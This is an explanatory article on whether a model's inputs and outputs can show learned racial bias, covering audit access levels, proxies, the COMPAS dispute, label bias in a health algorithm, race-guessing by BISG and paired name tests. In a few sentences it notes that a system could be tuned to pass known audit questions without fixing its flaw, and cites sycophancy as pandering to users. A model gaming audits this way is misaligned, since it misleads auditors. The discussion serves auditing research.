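# Can a model's outputs alone show that it has learned racial bias?

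## What can be seen from outside a model, and what "learned racial bias" can mean

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to score loan applications, rank job candidates and estimate risks. People who want to know whether such a model treats racial groups differently can often see only its inputs and outputs. Whether these can show that the model "has learned racial bias" depends on how much the investigator can see and on what the phrase means, since people use it for at least four different claims.

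A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Cen and Alur (2024) write it as f(x) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a paper on what auditors of AI systems need to see. For a lender, x might be an applicant's income, debts and postcode, and f(x) the estimated probability of repayment. In their general form, f returns a probability distribution over possible outputs, so it also covers language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

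Developers choose the general shape of the function and decide what counts as an error. They do not choose the numbers inside it, the parameters or weights, which may run to billions. A training procedure sets those. It runs the model on past cases, compares each output with what actually happened, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, many times over. With θ for the weights and n past loans, training looks for a θ that makes this quantity small:

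(1/n) × Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here yᵢ records whether borrower i repaid, and "loss" measures how far the model's estimate was from that record. The formula has no term for race, and no programmer writes a line that lowers the score of Black applicants. But if an input that correlates with race also correlated with repayment in the old records, the procedure will give that input weight whenever doing so reduces the error. "Learned" here means that the function acquired a dependence through fitting rather than through an instruction.

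### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels by what an investigator can obtain. Their terms include activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way from input to output, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

| Access | What the investigator has | What it permits |
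|---|---|---|
| Output-only ("black-box") | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Running test sets; searching by hand or by program for inputs that produce bad outputs |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | Searches that those probabilities guide |
| Internal ("white-box") | Weights and activations, and the ability to alter them | Studying the mechanism; changing it to see what follows; fine-tuning |
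| Data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a design decision |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as partial access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), however, puts it under output-only access. The second classification seems better, because a chain of thought is text that the model produced, and reading it reveals none of the weights.

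Most outsiders can see a model's outputs and little else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the standard case of output-only access as an external regulator who arrives after an incident; deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and designs, which raises demand for methods that need only outputs.

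Casper and colleagues think such methods are too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A loan form with twenty yes-or-no questions allows over a million different applications, and a language model accepts any text. Investigators can't test every input, so they test the ones they think are relevant, and their results depend on that selection. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists by producing one, but without further assumptions it can't show that there are none.

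Some of their other arguments apply directly to race. A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Commercial products also often have several parts, and if a filter sits between the model and the user, an outsider who gets an even-handed answer cannot tell whether the model or the filter produced it.

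Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate what internal access adds. Suppose an investigator worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. If she can see only its outputs, she has to look for pandering in the answers she collects. Internal access also lets her test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, the model seems to have no basis for pandering, which is stronger evidence that it doesn't pander than many even-handed answers would be. The same reasoning would carry over to race. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for reading activations are still imperfect, so a classifier that finds nothing may be a poor classifier.

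Cen and Alur ask what an auditor would miss without access to the trained model. The same training data can yield many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the rest of the training process. Knowing only the training procedure, or only the architecture without its weights, also leaves many models possible. An auditor therefore needs access to the trained model to learn how that particular system behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor should at least be able to query the model, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Access to the weights would let the auditor inspect every component.

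Cen and Alur also see advantages in auditing only outputs. The developer can keep its trade secrets, and the auditor can test a system before release, on situations that have not yet come up, and reuse the test after the developer rebuilds the system's internals. Models are also easier to audit this way than people are. To audit a hiring committee, someone would have to give its members stacks of applications to judge, and they could misreport their preferences while being observed. But Cen and Alur overstate the case when they call the results of output-only audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. A developer could fix the system's behavior on the test cases alone, and their own list of open problems includes making sure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

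The two papers disagree less than it may seem. Cen and Alur accept that outputs reveal nothing about a developer's intentions and that an auditor will often need more than outputs, while Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears once the purpose of the audit is specified. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that reports, among other things, the rates at which a tool selects members of each racial group. Cen and Alur doubt that this needs anything stronger than output access, given a suitable set of applicants, because the law concerns outcomes and not process. The objections of Casper and colleagues do apply when an auditor wants to make a claim about the model's reasoning.

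### Observed and constructed inputs

Output-only access can take two forms. An investigator may have a file of applications from real people, with the model's decision on each. These are observed inputs: they come from ordinary use of the model, and she did not control their contents. Or she may be able to write and edit applications herself and submit them to the model. These are constructed inputs.

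Under the New York rules, as Cen and Alur describe them, an auditor must use historical data from the tool's actual use, and may use test data only when there is too little history for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid the use of inferred race, so applicants who never stated their race are left out of the racial comparison, which can quickly shrink a large dataset.

Observed inputs are the cases that matter, in the proportions in which they occur, but race in them is correlated with income, neighbourhood, schooling and much else. An investigator who constructs inputs can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, though she may unknowingly write applications unlike any real person's. Cen and Alur warn that an auditor can build test data in several ways and that the choice may change the result considerably.

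They also find a problem with the phrase "statistically significant". A significance test starts from a presumption, such as that the tool complies with the law, and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Because the test can't confirm the presumption, a finding of "no significant difference" may mean that the tool treats groups alike or that there was too little data to tell. A presumption of compliance therefore gives an employer a reason to hand over as little data as possible. If the law presumed non-compliance, the employer would benefit from handing over more.

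### Four claims about one bank

Suppose a bank's model receives each applicant's name, income, debts, postcode and years in their current job, and approves or refuses the loan. The form does not ask for race. An investigator who knows the applicants' race from another source finds that the model approved 70 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants.

That is an outcome difference: the model's outputs differ on average between racial groups. With R for race, and f(x) equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, it comes to

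E[ f(x) | R = white ] − E[ f(x) | R = Black ] = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

where E stands for the average over applicants. Cen and Alur use the size of this gap to define one common standard of fairness, statistical parity, which requires it to stay below some chosen tolerance. The gap belongs to the model and the applicants together. If the bank opens a branch in a richer Black neighbourhood, the figure may fall without any change in the model.

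Cue sensitivity means that changing a racial cue in the input changes the output. A racial cue is a feature that signals race, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label. Suppose c is a name common among white Americans, c′ is a name common among Black Americans, and z is everything else on an application. The model is sensitive to the cue for this applicant if f(z, c) differs from f(z, c′). An investigator tests this by submitting the same application under both names.

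A model can produce an outcome difference without cue sensitivity. Suppose the bank's model ignores names and approves everyone whose debts are less than a third of their income. If a smaller share of Black applicants meet that condition, the 20-point gap can appear even though swapping names changes no decisions.

A stronger claim is that the model has a learned representation of race. This means that the model computes some internal quantity h(x) whose values differ systematically between racial groups, and that it uses h(x) to produce its output, so altering h(x) alters the decision.

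Cue sensitivity does not show that a model sorts applicants by race. If three borrowers in the training records shared a first name common among Black Americans, and all three defaulted, the fitted model might lower the scores of applicants with that name only. It might treat every other name common among Black Americans as it treats white applicants' names. A test with the one penalized name would show cue sensitivity, even though nothing inside the model sorted applicants by race.

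The fourth claim is that the behaviour is discriminatory, meaning wrongful or unlawful. Facts about the model can't establish this without a moral or legal standard, and standards change, as they have in US lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, and for decades the regulation under it, Regulation B, also referred to an "effects test", or disparate impact test, which lets a plaintiff challenge a neutral policy that disadvantages one group more than others and lacks a legitimate justification. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

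The bank's 20-point gap could have supported a claim under Regulation B in June 2026, if the bank had no good justification for its criteria, but the same model outputs could not by themselves support one in August. If the loans are mortgages, the answer differs again, because, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out, the change does not affect disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and state law. The change may not last. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes a suit the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought against the rule in October, and Perera (2026), in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, reported in November that the Bureau was asking a federal judge in Washington to uphold it.

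A learned representation of race does not settle the legal question. The amended regulation bars creditors from using race as a variable in a credit score. But if training produced an internal quantity that tracks race, and nobody at the bank intended or knew of it, it is at least unclear whether the new wording covers the case. A person may well still consider this wrong, because the applicants lose their loans regardless of intent.

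The claims do not imply one another in the reverse direction either. A model might lower applicants' scores for having typically Black names, yet produce equal approval rates because the bank's Black applicants happen to have higher incomes. Or it might infer race from postcode and employer but ignore names, so a name test would find no effect.

### Why deleting the race field does not remove race

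A model can sort people by race even if race is not one of its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies, meaning they are statistically associated with race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose training data contain nothing on skin colour. The bank's system learns that people from one postcode often default, and uses the postcode to predict defaults. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, this seemingly neutral criterion also sorts people by race.

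Computer scientists call this redundant encoding because the data hold the same information twice, so deleting the race column removes only one copy. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) treats redundant encoding as the standard way "fairness through blindness" fails, and adds that it can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody recognises it. Its best-known form is redlining, in which a business denies service to an area where a group is over-represented.

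A proxy can also be a combination of features, none of them very telling alone. Suppose that half of all applicants are Black, and that some feature applies to 80 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white ones. Learning that it applies to someone raises the probability that the person is Black from 50 to 80 per cent. Now take three such features, unrelated to one another within each group. For an applicant who has all three, the probability is

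0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520

or more than 98 per cent. A compliance officer who checks the fields one at a time would see three moderate correlations and might pass them all. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on proxies in lending, reports that practitioners often grade features as low, medium or high risk, and that it is unclear how to set thresholds that work across demographic groups. With language models the checking is harder still, since the input is free text. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) finds it unsurprising, given the web pages and news that go into their training, that such models can recover race from a wide variety of proxies.

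Removing every proxy is hardly an option. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that income, credit score and debt all correlate with race and that lenders routinely use them because they predict repayment. A model without them would have almost no information about an applicant's ability to repay. Somebody therefore has to make a non-statistical judgement about which proxies are acceptable. In the method of *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), an algorithm finds where a model uses a proxy, and a separate normative judgement determines which uses are inappropriate and need repair. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveyed the definitions in use and concluded that the term has no single clear meaning and covers a cluster of related concerns.

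Reliance on a proxy also doesn't show that a model represents race. The bank's model may mark down a postcode because the local factory closed, or because the postcode helps it separate Black applicants from white ones and doing so helped it match the old records in training. Either could produce the same refusals.

### The steps from outputs to a conclusion

An investigator must take several steps to get from the bank's outputs to the claim that its model has learned racial bias, and she can stop at most of these steps with a smaller claim that is still true.

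1. Collect past decisions, compare outcomes between racial groups, and work out how much of the gap other differences between the applicants account for.
2. Submit pairs of applications that differ in one racial cue, and compare the answers.
3. Show that the cue stands for race, since a name or a dialect may also suggest class, age or region.
4. Justify extending the result from the inputs she tried to those she did not.
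5. Deal with the possibility that quite different rules inside the model would have given exactly the same outputs.
6. Find out whether explanations drawn from the outputs, including the model's own account of its reasoning, narrow down those rules.
7. Where they do not, get access to the internals and look for a quantity that tracks race and affects the decision.
8. Name the legal or moral standard by which the behaviour counts as discrimination, and apply it to whatever the earlier steps have established.

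## What records of past decisions show

An investigator with records of a model's past decisions and each person's race can compare the decisions across racial groups without submitting any inputs to the model. If the records also include what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether police rearrested a defendant, she can compare the model's mistakes too. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and they rarely reveal what caused a gap.

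### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Suppose a model gives each defendant a high or low risk score. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a high score. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who received a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who received a low one. Scores are calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often, regardless of group.

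Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 members each, and far more people in group A have high scores. In both groups, 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend, and 20 per cent of people with a low score do. The score is therefore calibrated across the groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Low scores | 500 | 800 |
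| Low scorers who reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 80 / 720 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 160 / 280 = 57% |

A member of group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high score as a member of group B who will not. Yet a judge who sees a high score should expect the same 60 per cent risk in either case. The difference comes entirely from the number of high scores. If h is the share of a group with a high score, the false positive rate is

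0.4h / ( 0.4h + 0.8(1 − h) )

which rises with h. The conflict is not peculiar to these numbers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group will in general have unequal error rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It converts questionnaire answers and criminal history into scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. Its journalists kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to an arrest within two years.

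In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts for defendants with two full years of records give these percentages:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
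| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Medium or high scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Low scorers who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias largely on two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have had a low one.

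Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed each of the claims, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) recount in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. It defended the tool by two other standards, which it called accuracy equity and predictive parity. Accuracy equity requires the score to rank defendants about equally well in both groups. Predictive parity requires people with a higher-risk score to reoffend about equally often in both groups. ProPublica's own figures partly support Northpointe on both standards. The score put a randomly chosen pair of defendants in the right order about 62 per cent of the time in each group, and the reoffending rates among higher-risk defendants were 63 and 59 per cent.

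The two sides were mostly describing the same data in different ways. Across all defendants, 61 per cent of those with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 31 per cent of those with a low score. Suppose these rates had been the same for Black and white defendants. Because 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants scored above "low", their false positive rates would have been about 45 and 23 per cent, which are the rates ProPublica found. The gap in false positive rates is therefore real, but it adds little to the fact that a larger share of Black defendants scored above "low".

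ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders because of a processing error, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The overall reoffending rate was 45.1 per cent with the error and 36.2 per cent after correction. This matters more to Northpointe's side of the argument than to ProPublica's, because the surplus inflates the share of high scorers who reoffended. It has little effect on false positive rates, which use only people who did not reoffend, or on false negative rates, which use only those who did.

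Why did more Black defendants have higher scores? ProPublica tried to answer with a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a medium or high score while holding the others fixed. With p for the probability of such a score, its result for 6,172 defendants begins

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.269 × prior offences + …

and continues with terms for age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. From the coefficient of 0.477 ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

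That percentage applies to one kind of defendant: a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge, with no prior offences, who did not reoffend. The formula gives him an 18 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 per cent if he is Black. For an otherwise identical man with five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, so the Black defendant's is about a quarter higher.

A larger problem is that ProPublica had few of the 137 items COMPAS draws on, so its regression couldn't control for the rest. If Black defendants answered the questions about work or drugs differently, the regression would attribute some of the effect of those answers to race.

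Rudin and colleagues instead started from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales that summarise the questionnaire and the criminal record. The sum has no term for race. Only the two age terms can lower the score, so at any age the lowest scores should belong to people first arrested at that age with nothing adverse on the subscales. If the documentation were right, these minimum scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

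Rudin and colleagues fitted a curve relating COMPAS scores to age, in which each extra year lowers the underlying score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. They subtracted this age effect from every defendant's score, then trained several kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. For the most accurate kind, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after conditioning on age and criminal history.

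ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, so "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" is wrong to fault it for assuming that the score changes linearly with age. However, the regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 as equally old, although the age effect on the paper's fitted curve changes by about 0.8 over that range. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the race coefficient probably includes some of the effect of being younger.

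The evidence for weak dependence on race is also weaker than it looks. Suppose race shifts the score by a fixed amount d, independently of the other inputs, and half the sample is Black. Leaving race out then raises the mean squared error by about d²/4. The two errors above would correspond to a d of about 0.24, which is as much as a four-year difference in age shifts a young defendant's score. A shift of that size may matter to the people concerned, even though including race improves prediction only slightly.

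Such a shift would also not show that COMPAS used race. Rudin and colleagues had no data for the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One item is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, which they regard as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status. Race could be standing in for such answers in their models. They acknowledge that only the tool's designers could verify their reconstruction.

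In one test, a rule predicted rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Although the rule used only age, it reproduced roughly half of the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates.

Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that ProPublica could not consistently cite the error rates at all, because by controlling for age and criminal history in its regression, it had accepted those as legitimate grounds for a higher score. This seems too strong. An error rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended got a bad score, and someone may care about that burden whatever its cause. But the burden is a difference in outcomes, and neither ProPublica's regression nor the reconstruction establishes whether COMPAS had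 a representation of race.

### Two causal stories behind the same records

More data from Broward County might not have settled the matter. Hardt and colleagues construct two lenders whose scores work in different ways but whose records are statistically identical. Each applicant's record contains the group A (+1 or −1), the score R, and the outcome Y (+1 for repayment, −1 for default).

At the first lender, repayment rates differ between the groups. The lender sees X₁, a marker of group membership such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and X₂, a measure of financial activity that is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score, R = X₁ + X₂, adds or subtracts points according to the group, which Hardt and colleagues liken to profiling.

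At the second lender, repayment depends only on wealth X₃, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which contains no marker of group membership.

To see why the records match, split the joint distribution into three factors:

P(A, R, Y) = P(A) × P(R | A) × P(Y | R, A)

The first factor is easy, because each lender has equal numbers from the two groups. For the last factor, Hardt and colleagues choose the first lender's repayment rates and the random noise in X₂ so that Bayes' rule gives

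P(Y = 1 | X₁, X₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(X₁ + X₂)))

Repayment depends on X₁ and X₂ only through their sum, which is the score R. An applicant's group therefore adds no information about repayment once the score is known. At the second lender, repayment follows the same curve, with wealth in place of the sum.

The middle factor is the spread of scores within each group. In each group, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution as the first lender's scores, a mixture of two bell curves centred on A + 1 and A − 1. All three factors are now the same for both lenders, so selection rates, error rates, calibration and any regression on these variables must also be the same, however many applicants the file contains.

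Adding the input features to the file may not help. If a dataset contains X₁, X₂ and X₃, and X₃ equals X₁ + X₂, an investigator cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a formula uses the sum or its parts. The investigator also needs to know what the features mean or what causes what. Paired tests could distinguish the two lenders, because changing only the language field would change only the first lender's score.

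The distinction also matters for the remedy. Hardt and colleagues propose equalised odds, a standard that requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Both scores violate it, and subtracting A from either score corrects the violation. At the first lender this removes the adjustment for group membership, but at the second it introduces one, so two equally wealthy applicants from different groups get different scores.

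Hardt and colleagues also examined credit scores from a 2003 sample of 301,536 people in the US. At the common cutoff of 620, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The scores also predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people. The inputs are proprietary, and Hardt and colleagues point out that some, such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps, could vary with culture and hence race. They treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, but they do not take either a pass or a failure as proof of whether a score is fair.

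Because the distributions in this constructed example were chosen to match exactly, a larger sample of the same three variables could not separate the explanations. An investigator might still find that one explanation fits better if her file included further variables, or records from before and after a known change to the formula.

### Success rates among the accepted

Some investigators try to avoid these problems by looking only at the people a lender accepted. They reason that if the lender held Black applicants to a higher standard, those it accepted should repay more often than the white applicants it accepted. Equal repayment rates would then suggest that the lender held both groups to the same standard.

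Comparing repayment rates does not show whether a lender held two groups to the same standard, because the standard is the lowest chance of repayment the lender accepts, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone accepted. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying. Half of its white borrowers have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 70 per cent chance, so 80 per cent repay. Only a tenth of its Black borrowers have a 90 per cent chance and the rest have a 70 per cent chance, so 72 per cent repay. An investigator comparing these rates would conclude that the lender had been lenient towards Black applicants, even though it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

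The error can also hide discrimination. Suppose another lender has the same white borrowers but requires Black applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and every Black applicant it accepts has exactly that chance. Both groups then repay at a rate of 80 per cent, so comparing the rates does not reveal the higher threshold for Black applicants.

Hardt and colleagues point out formally that even if each score means the same in both groups, the success rate above a cutoff can differ, because the groups may be spread differently above it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, since most accepted people are well above the cutoff. The COMPAS figures of 63 and 59 per cent are open to this objection because they average over every score from 5 to 10.

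The right comparison is between applicants who were only just approved. Identifying them requires the lender's own estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, or something close to it, which a file of approvals and refusals doesn't contain. The file also has no repayment outcomes for the applicants the lender refused, so an investigator can't check whether they would have repaid.

### A case where the records located the cause

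US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such score, from a kind of algorithm that affects millions of patients. A score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for enrolment, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Scores from the 55th to the 96th percentile flagged a patient for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said.

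Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the researchers' dataset as containing, along with the algorithm's predictions, the data and the objective behind the algorithm and a rich set of patient outcomes. The objective, which is the quantity that training tries to predict, was the cost of a patient's care.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. This was a calibration test, but against an outcome the algorithm was not designed to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

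The same test would have found little wrong if it had checked the algorithm against its own target, cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But cost is a poor measure of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that unequal access makes white patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so to have higher costs. Statisticians call this label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome, or label, differs from what people care about by different amounts in different groups.

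The study could identify a cause, which the COMPAS analyses could not, because the researchers knew what the algorithm was designed to predict and had a separate measure of what it should have predicted. But their explanation does not require the algorithm to represent race. Even a model that had no information about race and predicted every patient's costs perfectly would rank Black patients below equally sick white patients whose care had cost more.

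Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, use a health-risk model to argue that some explanations require facts from outside the model. An analysis of the model might identify past spending as an important input, but it would not explain why low spending can indicate unmet need in one group and good health in another. That depends on who can get and afford care.

The same worry applies to COMPAS, because its records contain arrests, which measure crime imperfectly. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated for arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants commit further crimes. ProPublica quotes researchers on another risk tool who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts measured reoffending. Testing this would require a record of offences that does not depend on arrests, which would serve the same purpose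 as Obermeyer's data on illness. The Broward County file has no such record.

### When race itself is a guess

All these comparisons assume that the records state each person's race correctly. Outside mortgage lending, US law generally bars creditors from collecting this information. Regulators and companies have therefore estimated race from other information, notably in a series of car-loan enforcement cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York State have considered the same approach.

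The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname s with the share of each racial group that lives in a given area g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where r is a racial group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white, and that 0.3 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.1 per cent of its white population live in a particular area. The method gives a person with that surname in that area a 75 per cent chance of being Black. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which fails when relatives with the same name live near each other.

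*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that treating guesses of people's race as facts in a regression distorts the estimated group effects. Each estimate becomes a weighted mixture of the true group effects, because each guessed group contains people from other groups.

Suppose the bank approves 70 per cent of its 4,000 white applicants and 50 per cent of its 1,000 Black applicants, and the method mislabels the race of 200 people from each group. It is then right for 92 per cent of applicants. If the mislabelled people have the same approval rates as the rest of their true group, the bank will appear to approve 69 per cent of white applicants and 54 per cent of Black applicants, so the measured gap will be 15 points instead of 20.

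But mislabelled people are often unlike the rest of their group. A white person whom BISG labels as Black may live in a mostly Black area, and if that area is also poor, a lower income could make a refusal more likely. The reverse applies to a Black person in a wealthy white area. Suppose the bank approved only 40 per cent of the mislabelled white applicants and 80 per cent of the mislabelled Black ones. With the true approval rates unchanged, the apparent rates would be 42 per cent for Black applicants and 72 per cent for white applicants, and the gap would grow to 30 points.

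Xin and colleagues looked for both effects in North Carolina data that linked voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Errors in guessed race varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, and remained correlated with the part of the premium that the control variables did not explain. Depending on the analysis, disparities looked smaller or larger with guessed race than with self-reported race. Because these premiums vary only by ZIP code, and location is also used to guess race, the data may show the second effect more strongly than individual prices would.

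Earlier studies also disagree on whether BISG overstates or understates disparities. Xin and colleagues cite two analyses of mortgage data that found overstatement, and later work on loans that found understatement. The result can even depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how high the estimated probability must be before the auditor assigns someone to a group. They also cite a 2022 proof by Kallus and others that proxies alone generally cannot determine a single value for the disparity. An auditor with only names and addresses can then report the range of disparities consistent with the records. If that range includes zero, she has not yet established a difference in outcomes.

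## Paired tests that change one racial cue

In real records, names correlate with income, schooling and address. An investigator who writes the applications herself can remove that correlation by choosing which name goes on each one. Economists used this method to test employers long before anyone used it on language models.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Each employer usually got four, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one résumé of each strength a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago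 what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not think of them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap in callback rates at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 per cent. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30 per cent for white names but by less for Black names.

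Names were assigned to the résumés at random, so those with Black names were no worse on average than the rest. A gap too large to be due to chance must therefore have been caused by the names.

This result is still about averages, because no employer saw the same résumé under both names. Any employer who did would have noticed. Comparing different résumés takes large samples. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a more recent audit of human employers, calculated that it needed at least 10,612 applications and sent 36,880.

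A model is easier to test than a person because it can receive the same application twice with only the name changed. If the investigator submits the two versions in separate calls, the model has no record of the first when it answers the second. She can then compare the two decisions.

### The paired effect and McNemar's test

Suppose an investigator submits N applications to the bank's model, each once with name A and once with name B. The paired effect is

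acceptance rate with name A − acceptance rate with name B

Applications that the model accepts under both names, or refuses under both, add the same amount to both acceptance rates, so they cancel out. If n_A is the number accepted only with name A, and n_B the number accepted only with name B, the effect is (n_A − n_B) / N.

Suppose a model accepts 60 of 1,000 applications only with name A and 30 only with name B. The name's effect on the acceptance rate is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

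McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily have produced this. If the name made no difference, a pair with two different decisions would be as likely to favour one name as the other, so the 90 disagreements should split roughly 45 to 45. The test statistic measures how far they depart from that:

χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B) = 30² / 90 = 10

If names had no effect, a value of 10 or more would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time, so p is about 0.002. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 9.3 here, which leads to the same conclusion.

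The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. If the same 90 disagreements had come from 10,000 applications, p would still be 0.002, but the effect would be only 0.3 points. With 100 applications and a split of 6 to 3, the effect would again be 3 points, but chance could easily explain it.

The average can also hide differences that cancel out. In the example, the decision differed between the two names for 90 applicants, or 9 per cent, although the paired effect is 3 points. If the disagreements had split 45 to 45, the effect would have been zero, and an auditor who reported only the average would have missed any applications in which the name affected the decision.

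### When the model disagrees with itself

The name may not have decided all 90 cases, though. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get two different answers. If a model accepts an applicant 90 per cent of the time, two identical calls will give different answers 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

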